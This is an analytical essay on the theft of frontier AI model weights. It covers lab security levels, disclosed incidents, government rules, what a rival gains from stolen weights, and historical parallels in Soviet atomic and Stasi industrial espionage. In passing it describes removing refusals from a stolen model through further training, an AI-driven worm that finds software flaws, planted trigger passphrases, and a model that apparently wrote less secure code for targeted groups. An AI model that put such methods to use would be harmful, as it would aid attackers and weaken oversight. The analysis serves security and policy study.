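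Anthropic's published controls fit her estimate. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists controls that it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. They include research tools that give no direct access to the weights, an insider-threat programme, and temporary access that a second employee must approve. The first two are close to RAND's description of SL3. Others, such as planting fake weights to catch intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices, are familiar from intelligence work. A laboratory that did all of this well would be hard for a criminal gang to steal from, but it would still have weights on networked machines, which an OC5 team with several years could probably reach.

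Since Thiergart's estimate a year and a half ago, both companies that have written in detail about their security in 2026 have strengthened it, while attackers have gained AI that finds software flaws. SL3 with some SL4 measures is a reasonable guess for the best-protected labs in late 2026, but the others may not meet even SL3.

The most informative documents since then have been Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its policy requires every three to six months. Anthropic published the first in February 2026, with a section on its notable security controls. The August report disclosed an incident that The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. They used Mythos Preview this way for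 about two weeks. The contractors could only use the models, and nobody took any weights.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned only from an outsider's tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The people responsible were contractors with a stolen key, far less capable than a foreign intelligence service. The incident is weak evidence about how well the weights are protected, because the system that guards them ought to have much better monitoring than one that issues keys to contractors. It is stronger evidence that a well-funded laboratory can miss an intrusion for weeks.

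Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic disclosed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, presuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders have little other evidence. OpenAI cites two widely used security certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors award these after checking that a company has a sound system of controls and operates it, but they do not test whether those controls would stop an OC4 attack.

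Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports are also a limited check on security. Anthropic must bring one in when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. It selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. Experts in network break-ins do test the laboratories. In November, for example, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in its systems. Such tests help the company, but outsiders can use them to estimate the chance of theft only if someone publishes how far the testers got.

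Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. A company could still publish an overall rating of its security without giving those details. If a team as skilled as a state's hackers had a year to reach the weights and failed, a one-line statement from that team saying so would be better evidence of security than any of the frameworks.

### The record of theft

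The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No laboratory or government appears to have confirmed one since.

At least two companies' model weights have leaked. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In early 2024 a customer's employee leaked a compressed copy of an older model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. These leaks became known because the files appeared on public websites, whereas a spy would have kept them private.

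The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved the chips, networking and software of the data centres where Google trains its models, but no weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022, and Google did not become suspicious until the end of 2023. A former CIA officer told a Senate hearing in April that Ding later built a company with the technology, as reported in Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*.

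Thiergart finds the case worrying because most people regard Google as a leader in security, yet an employee still took more than 500 documents. The employee's method needed only ordinary office skills. It would not have worked for weights, which run to terabytes and are too large to paste into a note. The case therefore shows more about how easily algorithmic insights can leave a laboratory than about how easily weights can. It is also a rare example of how long a theft can go unnoticed at a company with a large security team.

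In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported the theft more than a year later. OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders had no way to check.

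At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which reported the hearing, mentions earlier Chinese thefts of data on military aircraft but no stolen weights. The witnesses made a good case that China wants the weights and has the means to go after them, but this does not establish that it has stolen any.

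### What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

How reassuring the clean record is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Suppose someone thought, before looking at the record, that there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model. If four out of five such thefts became public, hearing of none should bring the estimate down to about 8%. If only one in five became public, it should fall only to about 26%. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, where *d* is the share of thefts that become public:

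chance of theft given silence = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

The lower value of *d* is more realistic. A theft becomes public only if the lab notices it and someone then discloses it, and both steps often fail. Google took well over a year to notice Ding's uploads, even though he was an amateur. Most of the state attacks that RAND's experts knew of never became public. A company that discovered a theft might keep quiet because the news could drive away customers and investors, or because it didn't want the thief to know it had noticed. The lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that states haven't stolen weights. It is stronger evidence that criminals haven't, because they would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom.

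Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies do not have American weights. Their models still trail American ones by months. The White House and American laboratories also accuse them of large campaigns to copy American models through distillation, which a company that already had the weights would have little reason to do. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with a commercial laboratory, for fear of revealing the theft.

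The record is an even poorer guide to the coming years. It mostly covers models that could do little AI research and so, on Aschenbrenner's argument, did not justify a top-priority operation to steal them. The labs have only now begun to build models that would justify one. A forecast of theft should therefore rest mainly on how attackers' capabilities compare with the labs' defences, and be lowered slightly to account for the years in which no theft came to light.

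### What governments require and offer

The EU has gone furthest in asking companies to state which attackers they aim to stop. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models set a security goal that must cover insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Each company decides whether to include state attackers too. The code also asks companies to report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Meta declined to sign the code.

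Most of what companies submit under the code stays with the regulator. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a fuller document, so it may have told only the AI Office which attackers it aims to defend against. If so, European officials know more than the American public about the security of an American company's weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a required level of security. Developers have to report an exfiltration of weights only if it results in death or injury. A rival state that stole a model to catch up would probably injure nobody, at least at first, so California might never learn of the theft that did the most to shrink the American lead. Anthropic (2026) proposed a wider regime in June, in which weight exfiltration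 would count as a critical safety incident. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported that six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could become the first outsiders to check security across the industry if the standards cover theft by states and the results become public. The White House has also told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but Defense One notes that it has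 not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology, in which the FBI has a specific task.

In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry bodies created these systems because they believed market forces would not produce enough security. The systems that worked had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties for falling short. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways to govern AI security.

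| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards backed by law | High, including defence against states | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Varies by firm |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

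These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried the first option on AI companies, but the ratings fit what the companies have promised so far. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend SL4 for the industry but decline to adopt it alone, because they fear falling behind competitors that don't. A legal standard would remove that reason, at least among American companies, because their competitors would have to meet it too.

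The weaker options can still help. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share threat intelligence with AI companies and give them access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting systems. This is close to what the designers of SL5 say they cannot get by themselves. Such help could let a company defend itself better against a state, though under self-regulation the company could refuse it.

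## What a rival can do with stolen weights

Stolen weights shorten a lead only as far as the rival can use them. Conversion is the share of the capability gap that the rival closes by using them, from 0 to 1. If a laboratory is eight months ahead and the theft leaves its rival two months behind, the rival has closed six of the eight months, so conversion is 0.75. The laboratory's security affects whether the theft happens, but conversion depends mostly on what the rival already has, especially its chips and engineers.

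### Getting a stolen copy to run

The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run them. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 10-terabyte model would fill 125. The thief also needs some memory for the text the model is working on, but any country with a few modern data centres has enough chips. Training takes far more chips than this: going by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, training it would have kept about 25,000 busy for a month, if each did a thousand trillion operations a second.

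Running the copy is cheap too. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher compared GPT-4's estimated $78 million training cost with the cost of running a large language model, usually less than half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text, often single words). At that price, $78 million pays for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are old, but running a model still costs far less than training one.

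The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how many layers of calculation it has, how they connect and what each one does. Banerjee assumes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal this. Nevo thinks a thief can't always work it out fully, but considers this a small problem compared with producing the weights. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on an online forum, one user pointed out that a weight file lists every block of numbers with its size, and probably a useful name, and that a thief could test the standard options for some of the missing details. Another guessed that the work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained.

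The second user also thought the question unrealistic, because thieves who could reach the weights could probably also take some of the code. That seems right. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and got into the company's internal code. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) uses this case to argue that a state could do much more.

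Stolen code may not suit the thief's chips. A Chinese laboratory might have to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different low-level software from Nvidia's. AI models can now help write that software. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described tests of how well models optimise software for Ascend chips. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A Chinese laboratory could therefore start writing the software with a Chinese model, then improve it with the stolen one.

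Distrust could limit how a rival uses a stolen model even after its engineers have it working. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission that China's leaders may fear relying on foreign technology, and that they know AI can carry its designers' worldview or even respond to a trigger its developers planted. He cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that found a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A government with these fears might use a stolen American model to write software that its own engineers check, but keep it out of weapons and command systems.

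Even a copy that runs perfectly doesn't include the training data, the methods or the skill of the team that made it. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little about research methods from the weights unless the laboratory had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. A commenter on his post doubted that this would work with current models. A rival that stole the weights could therefore match the leader's latest model but still be unable to build the next one, unless it had obtained the methods some other way.

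### Direct use, further training and research

A rival can gain most quickly by using the stolen model as it is. The owner can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's chips, and a thief can train away the model's refusals, as Nevo points out. The thief also escapes the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, encourage companies to deploy their models safely. Anthropic expects that once a model is capable of a task such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy it "in weeks, not years". A government with a stolen copy might need a few more weeks to get it running.

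A rival would gain much less from selling the model's services. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The state would also risk exposing its theft, because the owner could have trained the model to respond to a secret passphrase and could type it into the state's service. Banerjee thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but he doubts the copy would be worth much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

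A thief can also train the stolen model further, starting where the leader stopped. The thief could add its own military or scientific data, or train the model on tasks it wants done well. It could also use the model's outputs to train smaller models that suit its chips better. It could generate as much text as those chips allow without outsiders seeing it, whereas a company that distils a rival's model through a public interface has to avoid detection and pay for every answer.

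The thief's third option is to use the copy for AI research, where it could write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If this speeds up the research, the rival also progresses faster from then on, whereas using the model directly or training it further gives the rival a one-time gain.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a model, GPT-8, that it uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A rival that stole GPT-8 and ran it in secret could speed up its own research fivefold. He thinks this would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

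Suppose the rival is six months behind when the leader starts using this model, and that without it the rival makes one month's progress per month. After six months, the leader has done 30 months' worth of ordinary research, and the rival has only reached the point where the leader began. The lead is still six months on the calendar, but the rival would need 30 months at its old speed to reach where the leader is now. If the rival had stolen the model on the first day and got the same benefit from it, the two would have been level from then on, and the leader would have lost both its six-month lead and the chance to extend it.

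Making algorithmic research five times as fast would probably speed up overall AI progress by less than that. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumes that about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. On that assumption, overall progress would be about three times as fast. That would still be enough for a leader to pull away quickly from a rival that lacked the model.

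### Why internal models are the main prize

Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that AI labs' internal models may be well ahead of public ones at AI research. A rival gains more by stealing the weights of an internal model than those of a released one, because it can often get some use out of a released model through the public interface, even if the owner tries to block it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that internal models increasingly help build the next generation, so the effects of one security failure could carry over into later models.

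Banerjee argues that an unreleased model may not be so valuable to steal unless it speeds up research. By that standard, the laboratories' internal models have become much better targets this year. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies urged Washington to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research together with other countries. The think tank IFP says the letter implies that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signatories wanted the government to act, which may have influenced their view, but they could see models that outsiders could not.

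Harjas argues, as Aschenbrenner did, that stealing an automated researcher would erase the American advantage. That would follow if the advantage consisted entirely of the model.

### What a lead in chips preserves

The best reason to think that much of the US lead would survive a theft is that stealing weights doesn't give the thief any chips, and the US has far more computing power than China. Estimates of the ratio include roughly seven to one (Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*), about nine to one (Parrack) and roughly ten to one (ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*). Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which suggests that China will not close the gap soon with its own chips.

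Parrack then compares one leading American laboratory with its Chinese counterpart and gets a ratio of about 3.5. This is lower than the national ratio, presumably because more large companies share the American total. He estimates that this advantage may make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times faster if both sides have equally capable AI, as they would after a successful theft.

The research advantage is smaller than the advantage in chips because, as Parrack puts it, research "parallelizes imperfectly". Two experiments can run side by side, but one that builds on the result of another has to wait. A common way to express this is:

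speed advantage = (compute advantage)ᵃ

If *a* is 1, doubling the chips doubles the speed, and if *a* is 0, extra chips make no difference. Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so it corresponds to an *a* of about 0.5, where a laboratory needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Nobody knows the right value of *a* for research done by AI, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Leader's compute advantage | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 |
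|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (China pools its chips, American companies do not) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (Parrack's figure for leading laboratories) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 9 times (both countries pool all their chips) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The twofold advantage comes from *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company has 20% of the world's computing power and China has 10%, nearly all of it used by one company. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also describes pooling computing power as a way for China to catch up or even lead. A government that had just stolen the weights of the world's best AI researcher would have a strong reason to try pooling.

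The ratio of US to Chinese computing power could also change. Weaker export controls or more smuggling would lower it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the US had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but called the lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit what the US can build. Tighter export controls would raise the ratio. Anthropic cites an estimate that they would give the US about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

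### Whether chips would restore the lead

In Banerjee's example, a rival with the stolen model and Parrack's disadvantage in chips would do research at about 2.6 times the normal speed, while the leader would do it at five times. If the theft made them level, the leader would be 2.8 months ahead after six months, compared with six months ahead without the theft. Conversion would fall from 1 to about 0.5. The leader would need more than a year to regain a six-month lead.

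An advantage in chips can thus rebuild a lead, but this takes time. That is little help to a laboratory that meant to spend those six months on safety testing, since it would have to race for a year to rebuild its lead before slowing down. Parrack's own plan depends less on the lead. He suggests that the US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security, which a government could still do after a theft.

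A shortage of chips could hurt the thief more than the square-root rule suggests. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its AI researcher and 25% on the experiments those copies design. A rival with 3.5 times less computing power would need 109% of it to run the same copies and experiments. It could run as many copies as the leader, but many of them would be waiting for experiments to finish. The percentages are the scenario's guesses, but they show why a rival with fewer chips might not get Banerjee's fivefold gain from a stolen AI researcher.

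So far, though, Chinese laboratories have kept up surprisingly well with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If research speed depended only on the square root of computing power, Anthropic would have done research more than three times as fast as either of them and pulled steadily further ahead. In July, CAISI nevertheless estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only six months behind.

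A follower may stay close to the leader because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have real talent but have stayed close by using loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts do not think training on American models is the only explanation, and that the laboratories have also become more efficient. Whichever explanation is right, a rival that fell behind again after a theft could keep catching up in the same ways, so the leader might need much longer than a year to rebuild its lead.

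Anthropic expects chips to matter more in future because labs with more of them can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and it expects this feedback loop to get stronger as AI does more of the research. Parrack similarly argues that extra chips could not give a lab more good researchers in the past, but a lab whose researchers are AI models can use extra chips to run more copies of them. The argument is plausible, though both have a policy to defend. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and Parrack wants to show that the US has room to slow down.

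### Uses that need many copies and uses that need few

How much a rival's chip shortage protects the leader depends on what the rival wants to do. Replacing office work across an economy takes millions of copies of a model running all day. ChinaTalk compares AI systems to virtual employees and says their number depends directly on a country's computing power. With equally good models and a ninth of the chips, China could employ about a ninth as many. Parrack calculates that if China used half its chips for research and the US used the same amount of computing power for its own research, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. Geopolitics of AGI's *Decisive Economic Advantage* likewise warns against assuming that countries with equally capable models will get equal economic results.

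A cyber operation needs far fewer chips. Clark describes an experimental computer worm that used an open-weight model to find weaknesses in each new target and devise attacks on them. The model was small enough to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the worm ran it on chips in machines it had already infected. A stolen frontier model would need dozens of chips or more, a tiny fraction of the chips China has. A state could run thousands of copies for a campaign it considered important.

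Parrack replies that America's advantage in chips would give it several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. More defenders would find more flaws, but extra chips do little to make users install the fixes sooner.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) said that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country that is short of chips can still gather enough for one project by taking them from other projects. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, suggested in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that limiting the chips available for running models is more about productivity than particular national security uses.

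| Use of the stolen copy | Chips needed | Effect of having fewer chips than the leader | Likely conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations and intelligence analysis | Dozens to thousands | Small | Close to 1 while the copy is current |
| AI research | A large share of a leading laboratory's chips | Slows experiments, so the leader can pull ahead again | High at first, perhaps half after six months |
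| Work across the economy | Most of a country's AI chips | Limits the number of copies in proportion | Low |

The conversion figures are rough judgements, but their order is fairly reliable. That order is unfavourable for the US because chips best protect its economic lead. Plans that depend on a lead usually rely on an advantage in military or research capability, which a thief could reduce with far fewer chips.

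### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model stays the same unless the thief trains it further, while the leader keeps improving its own. Nevo says the importance of this difference depends on what the attacker wants. A model good enough to help with a terrible attack remains dangerous even if its maker has a better one a few months later. A model's age matters much more in a contest over which country has the most capable models.

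The copy also loses value as the rival's own models improve. If the rival would have built an equally good model in nine months, the theft gives it a head start of nine months at most. If stealing the weights took two months and getting them to run took another, six months would be left. After that, the copy itself would no longer give the rival an advantage, but the rival would keep whatever it had learned by using the copy for research.

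*AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The leading Chinese laboratories would gain less than that, because their released models are only about half a year behind. A country with no frontier laboratory could make up years, but it would probably have too few chips and engineers to gain much beyond using the model itself. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little from them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

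The scenario also shows how stolen weights might age in the hands of a strong rival. China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, while its American owner is updating the weights every day. By August, China has trained its copy further but is two months behind. Its AI makes research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for the newer American model. *AI 2027* attributes the slower Chinese pace mainly to a lack of chips. The scenario illustrates how a leader could still be ahead six months after a completely successful theft, but it is not evidence about what would happen.

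### One chance or many

In *AI 2027*, American security tightens after the theft. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, then orders the company to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees. China considers another attempt but has to train its own models from then on. Banerjee also suggests that attackers might get only "one chance", because a laboratory that discovered a theft would greatly strengthen its security.

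A thief that expected only one chance would have to decide when to use it. Stealing today's model would give up the chance to steal a better one next year, but if the thief waited, the laboratory might improve its defences first. The best time would probably be soon after the laboratory had built a model that could do most AI research by itself, and before it had secured that model. A state could therefore already have access to a laboratory's systems and be holding back, which is another reason not to take much comfort from the lack of confirmed thefts.

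But the owner tightens security only if it notices the theft. Banerjee himself wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard. Nevo's account of the SolarWinds attack supports him. A group that investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in software updates that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them to attack further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers went uncaught for about 14 months. A thief that stayed inside an AI laboratory for that long could copy each new model as the laboratory finished it. The thief's copies would never be more than a few weeks old, and its lack of enough chips to train such models itself would hardly matter.

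## How much time theft saved in earlier technology races

There is no publicly known case of a rival using a stolen frontier model, so estimates of how much a rival would gain from one have to rest on reasoning about chips and research speed. Earlier technology thefts provide evidence of what thieves have achieved in practice, and the closest comparison is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets. Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reviews the histories of that case and concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it.

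### What the spies passed on

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. Both bombs used ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a nuclear chain reaction began.

The Soviets received the plutonium design from two physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain, and Ted Hall was an American who offered to spy in 1944, when he was 19. The second copy reassured the Soviets that the FBI had not planted the first. This mattered to the Soviet project's leaders, who had reason to believe they would be executed if the test failed.

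Spies also passed on methods for separating the uranium isotope used in bombs, plans of the separation plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, data on a Canadian reactor, and part of a bomb's trigger. In all, they delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Assadi calculates that fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies.

According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), American security officers caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs in 1949, after he had returned to Britain. The public learned about Hall only in 1995, and *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) described a fourth Los Alamos spy more than 70 years after the war. If a frontier AI laboratory had a spy today, the public might not find out for decades.

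### What the Soviet Union still had to do

A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, and making these was most of the work. The Soviets first needed uranium ore. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the US and Britain had bought up 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the best American ore was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help process the ore.

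The Soviets searched for new uranium deposits across Central Asia, mined poor ore in the Urals and brought in German specialists to turn the ore into metal. They also seized uranium in Germany and central Europe around the end of the war, which by their own account saved them at least a year. Making the metal required very pure calcium. One East German factory was sending them 30 tons of it a month, while the entire US produced 3 to 5 tons a year.

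The Soviets had the American bomb design for almost four years before they had the plutonium to use it. They first had to build reactors to turn uranium into plutonium. Their first small reactor started up in late 1946 and their first production reactor in mid-1948, but they did not have plutonium metal until mid-1949. They tested a bomb within months.

The stolen design did help the Soviets with their shortage of uranium. It used plutonium, which they could make from their poor ore. Separating enough bomb-grade uranium from that ore for the simpler design would have been slower and more expensive. Assadi concludes that the West undermined its attempt to control the raw material by failing to protect its designs. Stolen weights could similarly undermine controls on chip exports, because the thief would not have to train the model.

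### Estimates of the time saved

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which Assadi considers the most thorough history of the Soviet programme in English, estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. On that estimate, the spies saved two to three years. *Atomic Secrets* (2016), a blog post on the case, reports estimates ranging from 18 months to five years.

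In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin doubts that spying saved the Soviets any time, because they put so much work into checking and adapting what the spies sent. Richard Rhodes, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Dark Sun*, retells a story about Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project. When his physicists brought him a new formula, Kurchatov would compare it with the American papers he kept in his safe and, if the two differed, send the physicists away to try again. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to measure, since the Soviets redid all the work themselves.

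Assadi is probably right to reply that checking a design is easier than inventing one, but the design was not what delayed the Soviets. Most of any time saved must have come from knowing which route to take and avoiding mistakes in building the plants. Wellerstein says the Soviets had some stolen information about making the material but had to work out most of the process themselves, which favours the lower estimates. They also learned from a public source, the Smyth Report, which was the US government's official account of the project, published in August 1945. The Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for their engineers.

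We can put the estimates in proportion by asking how much longer the Soviet lag would have been without the spies. The actual lag, from the first American atomic test to the first Soviet one, was 4.1 years.

| Time saved by spying | Soviet lag without it | Share of the lag removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gordin's doubt) | 4.1 years | 0% |
| 18 months | 5.6 years | 27% |
| 2 to 3 years (Holloway) | 6.1 to 7.1 years | 33% to 42% |
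| 5 years | 9.1 years | 55% |

Even on the highest estimate, Soviet atomic espionage, one of the most successful thefts in history, removed only about half of the lag behind the US. Measuring the lag by first tests also overstates how far the Soviet Union had caught up, since at the end of 1950 it had five atomic bombs and the US had 298.

Five bombs may still have been enough to change what Stalin was willing to do. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the US would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Assadi argues that without the spies the Korean War might have started later or not at all. Nobody can know that, since Stalin had other reasons too. But a lead can lose much of its value well before the rival catches up.

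### How the Americans misjudged their lead

Gordin found that none of the main American forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb explicitly took spying into account, which is the mistake that an effective lead is meant to prevent. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

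Spying explains only part of these errors. The CIA was wrong by almost four years, which is more time than Holloway thinks the spies saved. Its analysts had also overestimated the shortage of uranium. They knew about the calcium shipments and calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But known Soviet ore could supply far less than that, so they trusted the ore figures instead. According to Steury, they believed the lack of good ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviets gained from spying.

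People who expect China's chip shortage to preserve the American lead after a theft are making a similar argument. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviets down, but Stalin could put the bomb ahead of everything else in a ruined economy. Gordin thinks this is what Groves and the others failed to foresee. Estimates that assume China would keep allocating its chips as it does now may be too reassuring for the same reason.

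### East Germany's industrial spies

The atomic bomb was one project, and historians can only guess what would have happened without the spies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses far more data, taken from the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Its roughly 190,000 entries, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, give the date each item arrived, the code name of the source and keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match about 150,000 items to 16 industries.

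They then compared the stolen information with the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each industry. Their measure, total factor productivity, is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in the gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (items stolen over the past three years ÷ the industry's output) + other factors

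The other factors include each country's patent applications, which stand in for its own research, and the size of the gap at the start. If spying helps, *ρ* should be negative. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated it at −0.049, with the gap in logarithms and output in millions of euros. If an industry received 1.4 more items per million euros of output than usual, which is one standard deviation, its gap would narrow by about 7% over three years.

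The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson predicted the flow of information from informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. In a second test, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the original estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen material, and found no sign that the material helped any of them catch up with West Germany.

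The published study estimates that without spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper had implied about 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. By the working paper's figures, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. The published estimate implies that the ratio would have been about 3.3 without the spying. Two decades of spying by nearly 3,000 informants therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap.

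Electronics was the Stasi's main target. The working paper estimates that West German electronics companies were about five times as productive as East German ones in 1989, and would have been more than six and a half times as productive without the spying. Even with the spying, the gap was wider than in 1972.

The Stasi gave a "very valuable" rating to under 3% of the items it assessed, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Spying worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because its engineers there knew enough to use what they received. Holloway made the same point about Soviet physicists. The two East German findings suggest that a leading Chinese laboratory would gain a lot from theft, because it is only months behind and would be seeking one extremely valuable file.

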